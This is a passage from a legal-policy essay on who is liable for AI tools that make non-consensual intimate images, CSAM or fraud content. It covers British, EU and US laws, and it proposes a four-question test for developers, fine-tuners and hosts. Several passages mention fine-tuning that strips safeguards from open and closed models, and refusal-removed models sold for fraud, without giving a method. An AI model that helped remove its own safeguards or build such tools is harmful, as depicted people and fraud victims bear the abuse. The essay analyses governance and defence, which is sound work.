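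Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier had made or supplied the thing for that use. They do not have to prove what the supplier privately wanted. An adapter that does little except undress people in images should meet this test even if its page has no description, but an image model recommended for product design should not, even though some people misuse it.

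A supplier can avoid conviction by proving that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent. A website, for example, could check that the person uploading a photograph is the person in it. Someone who publishes an undressing adapter for anonymous download has no comparable check, so the defence will rarely help them, and a court might conclude that the only reasonable step was not to publish the adapter.

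The CSAM offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also covers possession, because a person with a CSAM generator can make new images at any time. Those who possess or supply one have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The tool must have been "made or adapted" for creating CSAM, which should exclude a general-purpose model that somebody could misuse. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the offence extends to tools for some drawings and cartoons of children, while the Act's Scottish version covers only tools for photographs and realistic imitations of them.

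A host is not liable for either offence if it did not know what a file was when a user uploaded it and removes the file promptly once it knows. This resembles the EU hosting exemption. The knowledge must concern the particular file, so knowing that such tools are common on its site does not by itself make a host liable.

### The EU ban and the threshold for fine-tuners

In May 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed to add to the AI Act a prohibition on AI systems that produce CSAM, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not supply a system for that purpose, or supply one without reasonable measures to prevent such images. The prohibition also covers using a system to make them. The requirement to take preventive measures could apply to general-purpose image generators, which most of the other laws don't cover.

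The prohibition applies to AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. An undressing website is clearly a system, but a bare adapter on a model-sharing site may not be, even though a user can load it into existing software within minutes. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so a developer could not avoid the ban by making an app free and open-source.

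A separate part of the Act regulates providers of general-purpose models. They must document how they trained the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, although open-source providers are excused from some of the documentation. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person who fine-tunes such a model becomes the provider of the altered version if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original amount is unknown and cannot be estimated, the threshold for most models is a third of 10²³ operations.

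An abusive adapter will almost never reach that threshold. According to one tutorial that Hawkins and colleagues found, a home computer can train a likeness adapter in 15 minutes. At 100 trillion operations a second, that training would take 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the same computer would need more than ten years to reach the threshold.

The threshold sensibly spares thousands of small businesses from the duties of a large AI developer when they make modest changes to a model. But the amount of computing used for a change doesn't measure how dangerous the result is. A threshold low enough to cover abusive adapters would also cover the watercolour style and the law firm's contract assistant. And a fine-tuner who did become a provider would mainly have to document the modification, which would not stop anyone from using it.

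### Who may test for abuse

Laws against abuse tools can also obstruct people trying to find those tools. AI Forensics could test image editors on an AI-generated woman, but researchers who study CSAM can't do the equivalent in many countries, where realistic fake images of invented children are also illegal.

The British offences include a defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and others for the security services and the communications regulator, Ofcom. The first defence might cover a university researcher who keeps a CSAM adapter to build a detector, but the researcher would have to prove that defence after being charged. The British government has also announced that designated AI companies and child-safety organisations will be able to test models' safeguards, according to Briefly's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools' ability*, and this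 advance permission would be much more useful to them than a defence at trial.

Under Texas's AI act, a developer is not liable for a violation it discovers through adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This reduces the incentive to stay ignorant, which was the problem in the deep fryer case. Minnesota's law has no testing exemption. The Take It Down Act does not regulate tools, so a testing exemption is unnecessary, but it does protect some good-faith disclosures for scientific, medical or educational purposes.

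### Enforcement and makers who cannot be found

Early enforcement has concerned images and large services rather than model files. The first conviction under the Take It Down Act came in April 2026, according to LeoDex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law, creating national framework*. The Act criminalizes publishing images or threatening to publish them, so the conviction doesn't show how courts will treat tools. In January 2026 California's attorney general demanded that xAI, which was easy to find, stop Grok from producing NCII, citing the section of the civil code that AB 621 had just amended.

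The maker of an adapter may be anonymous and in another country. Britain's nudification offence covers British nationals and organisations acting abroad, but that extension does not cover a foreigner who uploads a file from their own country. Minnesota lets residents sue in their own state, but they still have to identify the defendant and collect any money awarded.

California and Texas partly solve this problem by making the maker's suppliers responsible. An undressing site may hide its owner, but it needs computers and, if it charges, a way to take payments. A computing company that has 30 days to respond and doesn't know the customer's business has a strong reason to end the contract. Civitai's ban on models of real people had already shown that such pressure can be very effective, but can also remove a lot of lawful work. It doesn't affect a volunteer who uploads free files under a false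 name.

The laws also vary in how they protect expression. AB 621 exempts political and newsworthy works and matters of legitimate public concern, though a picture is not newsworthy just because it shows a public figure. Britain's nudification offence has no exception for satire, so an artist who builds a tool for making naked caricatures of politicians would have to argue that the results are too obviously artificial to count as intimate images.

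### One adapter under eight laws

Suppose an anonymous fine-tuner uploads an adapter that removes clothes from photographs of adults, and gives it a meaningless name and no description. In Britain the fine-tuner has probably committed an offence, because a reasonable person who tried the adapter would see what it was for. In Texas the adapter falls outside the definition of a nudification application because it was not marketed, and prosecutors using the state's AI act would have to prove that the fine-tuner had no other aim. California's law may not apply because a single file is not obviously a "service", and the EU's ban may not apply because the file is not obviously a "system". Minnesota's law would probably cover the download, but it is on hold. The Take It Down Act would not apply until someone published an image made with the adapter, and Britain's CSAM offence would not apply to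 a tool made for images of adults.

If someone puts the same adapter behind a website with an "undress" button and advertises it, nearly all the laws regulating such tools apply, and the operator's private intentions matter much less. Legislatures broadly agree about businesses that sell fake nudes of real people, but they disagree about people who upload a tool without saying what it is for. Britain judges these uploaders by the tool's evident use, while Texas judges them by their intent.

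The statutes also differ on what a host or supplier must know before it is liable. If a victim reports the adapter to the site that hosts it, the British offence requires the host to remove it promptly. California gives a business that supplies an undressing service 30 days to stop. Minnesota's law, if the courts revive it, would not require a report, though it leaves Section 230 intact. The Take It Down Act gives the host 48 hours to delete the sample pictures but does not require it to remove the adapter that made them.

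## Proposed lines for developers, fine-tuners and hosts

The eight laws give different answers about the same undressing adapter, but lawyers and researchers have suggested more general rules. Most of these concern how careful companies should be, rather than when supplying a model becomes encouragement to misuse it.

### Liability for ignoring a safer design

Ben Anderson, while a law student at New York University, proposed replacing the Sony rule, which protects products with substantial lawful uses, with a "reasonable alternative design-plus" test. A developer would be liable for its users' copyright infringement if a reasonable and available design, policy or process would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and if omitting it made the model "not reasonably safe". The idea of an alternative design comes from product liability, and two copyright scholars, Menell and Nimmer, had already applied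 it to the Betamax. They concluded that Sony would still have won, because a safer recorder would have burdened lawful users heavily and protected copyright owners very little. Anderson added the "plus" because an AI company can do more than redesign its product. It can attack its own model to find weaknesses, ban repeat offenders and let outside researchers look for problems.

Anderson wanted to correct a perverse incentive. A company that supervises its users gains the control that vicarious liability requires, while one that publishes its weights and then has no contact with anyone is much safer from lawsuits.

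Anderson accepts that the test might slow AI development, though he thinks rich companies could bear the cost. He also considers whether companies would stop inventing safeguards for fear that courts would make them compulsory. Car makers have a reason to invent safeguards anyway, because drivers want safe cars, but some AI users prefer a model that copies freely, and customers of nudify apps do not want a filter.

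Anderson wrote before the Cox ruling made intent essential to contributory copyright liability, so Congress would probably now have to enact his test. The test would also make a careless developer liable for the same wrong as one that advertised infringement. It is therefore a good way to judge whether a developer took enough care, but a poor way to decide whether the developer encouraged abuse.

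### Better complaints and better decisions by hosts

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) examines how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai dealt with harmful models. In 2022 a YouTuber trained a language model on posts from an extremist 4chan board and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no policy for such a case. The company's chief executive first suggested adding warnings and switching off the online demo. Staff later blocked access altogether because they could not find a licence or access restriction that would limit the model to research.

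Gorwa and Veale distinguish between a model's intended uses, misuse that has happened and uses that are possible. They compare these to three legal standards: intent, knowledge and strict liability, which requires neither. Intended use is the easiest for a host to judge, since uploaders usually describe what they have made.

They suggest that hosts publish a complaint template, which they call an "evidence pack", so that people know what proof to send. Hosts could also scan descriptions for keywords, employ staff to look for abusive models and work with trusted outside organisations. A host would enforce only licences on an approved list, and uploaders could appeal.

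The evidence pack would help people show what an adapter does without running it. A woman who finds an adapter made to depict her may have no other way to show this, and running an adapter that generates CSAM may be a crime. A good template could let people submit the training captions or a specialist's test instead. But the pack would not settle what the host should do with the evidence.

### What defenders of open release want to protect

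A strict rule could hinder much useful work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that some safety research requires direct access to a model's weights. Security teams can run an open-weight model on their own computers while responding to an attack, and people can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting weights would also leave the underlying weakness in place. Researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning both Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. This is a good reason not to treat open release as uniquely dangerous. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples and close an account. An open-weight developer can do neither, so it has more reason to take care before release.

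Tse and colleagues largely accept this, although some of them work for Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models. Their framework would suspend the release of any model that crossed certain danger thresholds, and would judge a model by what a capable team could make it do after fine-tuning. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, first to vetted security partners, then through a paid service, and finally as weights. This could not prevent the Palo Alto startup from later selling a version with the refusals removed.

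The framework also recommends comparing a new model with what people can already get elsewhere. It warns that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little.

### Four questions, in order

These proposals and the case law can be combined into a four-question test that a court would apply to each party separately. No court or legislature has adopted the test, and parts of it would need new legislation.

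| Question | Evidence that would count | Not enough alone | Where it goes beyond current law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion: did the party affirmatively promote an unlawful use to an audience that would understand it that way? | Advertisements, sample images, replies to users, private messages about which customers to attract | Knowledge of misuse, a missing filter, an honest warning | It extends a copyright and patent rule to NCII and fraud |
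| Tailoring: does the party's own alteration lack a substantial lawful use? | Training data, differences from the parent model, likely use, safer alternatives | A possibility of abuse, or a long list of things the parent model could already do | It judges the alteration apart from its base model, and applies to wrongs outside copyright |
| Participation: did the party pay for, commission, train or generate the abusive item? | Orders, payments, uploaded photographs, prompts and results | Storing or listing a file that somebody else made | It can apply to a host even if only its software read the order |
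| Separate duty: did the party breach a duty of care or removal? | Safety tests, available safeguards, complaints and response times | The fact that somebody misused the model | It assumes duties that many courts and legislatures have not recognised |

Only promotion, tailoring and participation would count as inducement or its equivalent, and a party that did any of these would be liable for the abuse itself. Breaching a separate duty would make a party liable only for its own carelessness or delay, usually with smaller damages.

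Tort law already makes a similar distinction. In the talk that Tushnet records, McKenna, Heymann and Yen contrast a careless landlord with people who join in a common wrong and are wrongdoers in their own right. They would treat inducement, and supplying products with no substantial lawful use, as joining in. At the same conference, James Grimmelmann suggested that the three descriptions of a circumvention tool in section 1201 arguably match the kinds of intent recognised in Cox. He also complained that American copyright law has far too many overlapping and inconsistent tests for such cases, which is one reason to ask a few questions in a fixed order.

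Promotion comes first because words and pictures are usually the clearest evidence of purpose, and a court can assess them without technical analysis. The writer must have meant to promote the unlawful use, and the intended audience must have been able to recognise it. As in Grokster, someone must also have committed the unlawful act.

To assess tailoring, a court would compare the altered model with its parent. Loss of refusals alone would prove little, because Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safety training. If the lawful use depends on the consent of the person shown, the maker should have to produce evidence of that consent, because a maker who has permission can show it more easily than a victim can prove she never gave it. California already uses a similar presumption against deepfake pornography services.

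Participation needs a limit, or a company would be liable for every picture that a user tricked its software into making. It should count only if the order, or what the company already knew about the customer, showed that the work was wrongful. A prompt to undress the woman in an uploaded photograph would meet this test, as would an order from a customer who had already said he ran a fraud. Automated systems process many such orders without any employee reading them. Under the proposal, a company that designs a system to accept orders and take payment would still be responsible for what customers plainly asked it to do. American courts have not settled this, and some hosts would argue that Section 230 protects them.

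The separate duty would differ by party. Kamachee and colleagues describe a 2025 Arkansas law that lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake, if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that common industry practices such as adversarial testing, risk analysis and outside audits are becoming a baseline for reasonable care. A court should still examine whether those practices make sense. It should also expect less of a university laboratory than of a large company, because some precautions, such as releasing a model in stages, are much harder for a small team.

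### Eight cases

The table applies the test to eight invented cases. Its last two columns give the harm done by each kind of mistake, because a rule that caught every abuser would also punish many lawful developers.

| Case | Result | Fact that would reverse it | Cost of wrongly finding liability | Cost of wrongly finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A base image model whose developer filtered the training data | No liability | Staff helped an undressing service restore what the filter had removed | Even careful developers stop publishing weights | Victims can sue only those who altered or used the model |
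| A base image model whose developer dropped the filter after complaints | Not inducement, but possibly careless | Messages show that the developer wanted abusive customers back | Developers never try filters, or never correct bad ones | A company profits from abuse it knew how to limit |
| A likeness adapter with a neutral description | Not inducement | The sample images show the person naked without her consent | Parody, self-portraits and film work disappear | A tool for abusing a particular person stays online |
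| An undressing model offered for anonymous download | Liable for tailoring | Many people use it with consent, and no safer tool would meet their needs | Some adults lose a way to edit pictures of themselves | One file can create any number of victims |
| A refusal-removed model for security testing | No liability | The maker kept improving it for a customer it knew was a fraudster | Testers lose a tool that criminals already have | Fraudsters get help for free |
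| The same weights sold for fraud | Liable for promotion | The "victims" are staff whose employer agreed to a test | Security trainers become afraid to describe their work | Sellers can recruit fraudsters openly |
| An automated redistributor | No liability unless it ignores a valid complaint | It looked for models advertised for abuse and promoted them | People with cheap computers lose compressed copies of lawful models | Abusive models run on more computers |
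| A host running paid deepfake requests | Liable for participation in sexual requests made without consent | The person shown had confirmed that she wanted the images | The host closes a market that people use mostly for other work | Customers can order abuse for a few dollars |

#### The two base models

The developer of the filtered model did not promote abuse, tailor the model to it or make any abusive images. It also seems to have taken care. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025) called safeguards for open-weight models immature overall, but rated filtering above later changes to the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that a developer can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning too much trouble, so a court should not demand a filter that nobody can defeat.

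Dropping a filter is harder to judge. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* mentions one debated view of negligence, which compares the probability of harm multiplied by its size (P × L) with the burden of preventing it (B). Suppose the filter would have prevented about 300 fake nudes, and a court values the harm of each at $10,000, or $3 million in total. On this view, dropping the filter was careless if keeping it would have cost the developer and its lawful users $1 million, but reasonable if the filter would also have ruined the model for fashion and medical drawing, at a cost of $5 million. Nobody could calculate these sums exactly, but the parties should argue about how much harm the filter would have prevented and how much keeping it would have cost.

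The developer might also argue that a fine-tuner's later changes broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow a similar defence only when a user had bypassed a model's safeguards by sophisticated means, so that a company could not benefit from weak safeguards. On that reasoning, a fine-tuner who only switched off a filter that everyone knew how to disable would not break the chain.

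#### The likeness adapter and the undressing model

Suppose the neutrally described adapter depicts a real singer and its maker trained it on concert photographs. The maker has not promoted or tailored it for sexual images, although some users will probably make them. If the singer complains, the host should ask the uploader for evidence of consent and check how people are using the file. A private person has little public role to satirise, so the host should remove the adapter unless the uploader can produce consent. For a public figure, the host should require some sign of sexual use before removing it, because otherwise politicians could have every caricature taken down. This would be a new duty in most places, because laws such as the Take It Down Act cover images rather than adapters.

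GitHub drew a similar line between general and specialised tools. Gorwa and Veale describe a popular face-swapping program that GitHub kept online, though for a time people had to log in to download it. Some of its programmers contributed under anonymous second accounts, which suggests that they knew about the abuse and did not want their names connected with it, but is not evidence that they promoted it. In 2019 GitHub quickly removed copies of another program, which replaced women's clothes with naked bodies and did not work on men. Unlike the face-swapping program, which had obvious uses in film and satire, this one had almost no other use, so it would have failed the tailoring question even if its page had been blank.

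Promotion could still change the result for a general tool. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2023 complaint by an American campaign group about another face-swapping project on GitHub. The project linked directly to the country's leading site for sexual deepfakes. Under the proposed test, whoever added the link would have to explain it. The link might be innocent in a list of news coverage, but it would not be under the heading "see what our users make".

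#### The refusal-removed model and its fraudulent copy

The security tester's model and the fraud seller's copy have identical weights, so only the promotion question can distinguish them. A short advertisement may not be enough to answer it. "Writes bank messages that fool nine people out of ten" could come from a fraudster or from a company that trains bank staff to recognise scams. A court should look at where the seller posted it, what customers asked for and how the seller replied. A real training company would normally have a contract with the employer whose staff it was testing.

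#### The redistributor and the host

A redistributor whose software compresses every popular model changes only the size of the files. Even if one of them is an undressing model, compression did not make it abusive, so the tailoring question applies to the original maker. The redistributor should have to remove its copy after a valid complaint. The proposed test is more lenient here than Britain's nudification offence, because the redistributor may be a volunteer who converts thousands of files without looking at any of them. This leniency would not apply to a redistributor who chose files because of their abusive descriptions.

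The host of a paid market is in a different position because it receives the order first. Under the proposed test, it would be participating if it processed the reward for a request like the explicit ones that Civitai's own system labelled as depicting real people. It would not be liable if the order was for a dragon, or for an ordinary portrait that the customer later secretly used for abuse.

Hosts can promote imitation too. Gorwa and Veale reproduce an email that Civitai staff sent to an illustrator who had objected to a model of his style. The staff announced a contest for the best imitation, with a print from the illustrator's shop as first prize. The email was unpleasant, but copyright does not generally protect a style, so the contest may not have promoted anything unlawful. A contest for the most convincing nude of an actress who had not agreed to it would have been promotion of misuse,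 even if the host never awarded a prize.

### Sellers who use coded language

Sellers who know the rules can avoid explicit wording. Gorwa and Veale describe files on Civitai whose makers trained them to reproduce a particular person's likeness but didn't say so. Members of a forum might also use "holiday snaps" to mean photographs taken from a stranger's social media account. Someone who wrote "works best on holiday snaps" there would be promoting abuse, though the same words would be harmless on a photography site.

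The promotion question deals with this, as Hikma does, by considering the intended audience. A claimant should also have to prove, perhaps with the writer's earlier posts, that the writer understood the phrase. Otherwise a newcomer who repeated it could be liable for a meaning he didn't know. A host's moderators will often miss new slang, so hosts have good reason to work with outside organisations that follow these communities.

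Coded language would not help the maker of an undressing model much, because a court could judge how the model was altered without reading its description. It would help sellers of general-purpose models more. If someone selling a model for fraud communicates only in private messages, a claimant may find no evidence until the police seize somebody's phone. The test would miss some of these sellers, but guessing their purpose from the model alone would also catch novelists and security testers.

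### Uploaders nobody can find

A test of responsibility does little to stop someone who uses a false name and has no money. *The Open-Weight Paradox* acknowledges that liability gives businesses a reason to behave well but does little about non-commercial misuse. Many makers of abusive adapters are volunteers, so in practice the test would mainly affect developers, hosts, paid services and the companies that support them.

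A duty to remove files helps victims even when they cannot identify the uploader. Hosts could also require uploaders to prove their identity, but requiring this of everyone would be excessive. People have good reasons to publish lawful software anonymously, and a database of their names would itself be a risk. Gorwa and Veale note that American copyright law requires people to identify themselves when they contest a takedown, which may discourage anonymous programmers from defending lawful work. A narrower rule would require proof of identity only from people who earn money from sexual models or upload sexual models of real people. Many adult sites already require performers to prove their age and identity.

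Some files will remain available whatever hosts do, so applying the test cannot guarantee a victim that a file is gone. In 2023, people put Meta's first Llama model on BitTorrent, a network for sharing files without a central host, soon after the company had limited access to researchers. A model marketplace that opened the same year used similar technology specifically to resist moderation.

### Research with dangerous tools

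Researchers often need the same tools as abusers, and hosts that fear liability may remove those tools for everyone. In 2021 GitHub took down code that demonstrated how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's email software. Criminals were already exploiting the flaws, but security researchers normally publish such code once a fix is available. Many of them objected to the removal, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then drafted a rule against tools that supported ongoing attacks. After more criticism, it adopted a narrower rule aimed mainly at people who used GitHub's own servers to deliver malicious software during an attack.

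The final rule resembles the participation question. GitHub could host information about an attack but would not help carry one out. Security testers who publish a model with its refusals removed should be able to rely on the same distinction.

Some kinds of research are not protected. If a scientist builds an undressing model to train a detector, the model has a real lawful use, but people who download it anonymously will mostly use it for abuse. The scientist should be free to build it and share it with other researchers who agree to conditions, but not to publish it for everyone. This would make some results harder to check. For CSAM, even building the tool in private should require advance permission of the kind Britain has announced.

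Researchers also need protection from mistaken complaints. In 2020 GitHub removed a popular program for downloading YouTube videos after the American recording industry complained that it circumvented copy protection. GitHub restored the program after receiving legal advice and set up a $1 million fund to help developers who faced similar claims. Small hosts cannot afford such a fund, so a legislature that requires them to remove models should also give uploaders a cheap, quick appeal.

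### Countries with different laws

The promotion question refers to an unlawful use, but a use that is lawful in one country may be a crime in another. A satirist who makes a singing model of Xi Jinping may break Chinese law but be fully protected in France. In 2023 Hugging Face removed such a model, citing a ban on political activities in the licence of the software behind it. The company later said the rightsholder had requested the removal. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials had applied pressure, but they point out that governments could exploit broad licence terms to suppress criticism. When Chinese authorities demanded the removal of similar models from GitHub in 2021, many stayed available in Europe.

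Inducement should cover only uses that wrong an identifiable victim or exploit children, and that are unlawful both where the harm occurs and where the supplier is based. Non-consensual intimate imagery, fraud and child sexual abuse material would usually qualify. Insulting a head of state or asking a Chinese model about Taiwan would not. A government that wanted a host to remove other material could publicly ask the host, under that government's own law, to block it within the country.

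Some conflicts would remain. Countries disagree about sexual drawings of invented children, and Kamachee and colleagues expect some places to protect the consensual use of undressing tools as free speech. A supplier in a country with weak laws could also exploit the requirement that both countries forbid the use. Legislatures could drop that requirement for realistic CSAM, since almost no country defends such material. For the rest, hosts would have to show different files in different countries, although people could get around this by disguising their location.

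### Records that show good faith

A party accused of inducement will often say that it had a lawful purpose. That claim is more believable if the party wrote the purpose down before anyone complained. Each could keep a few records:

- An original developer could record what it filtered from the training data, what happened when it tested fine-tuned copies, why it added or removed each safeguard, and how it responded to reports of abuse. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever the data, training method or form of release changes significantly.
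- A fine-tuner could keep a list of the training material, a short statement of purpose, a comparison with the parent model and written consent from any real person the model depicts.
- A redistributor could publish its rule for choosing models, preserve each original description and record when it received complaints and removed files.
- A host could keep each complaint with its evidence, the decision, the reason, the time taken and the result of any appeal. For paid requests, it could also keep the order and any proof of consent.
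- An application operator could keep its filter settings, consent checks and records of closed accounts, along with every advertisement and its instructions to paid promoters.

A developer's model card, acceptable-use policy and licence should agree with one another. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes strengthening all three together, because a permissive licence leaves little room for the restrictions in a policy. A developer that forbids NCII in its policy but releases the model under Apache 2.0 sends a confusing message, though hardly a malicious one, since Apache 2.0 is a standard choice.

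Kamachee and colleagues point out that companies that disclose more about their safeguards attract criticism that silent competitors avoid, so a company's lawyers might prefer to keep no records. Courts can discourage this by asking why a large company has no record of tests that its competitors routinely run.

Hosts and application operators would also store sensitive information about lawful users. A service can show that it checks orders for sexual images of real people without keeping every private conversation. It could keep those orders, restrict who can read them, and delete them after a fixed period unless somebody has complained.

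The amount of paperwork should depend on the size of the party and how dangerous the model is. Someone who publishes a watercolour adapter as a hobby should not have to pay for an audit. A list of the training pictures and two sentences about the adapter's purpose would be enough.
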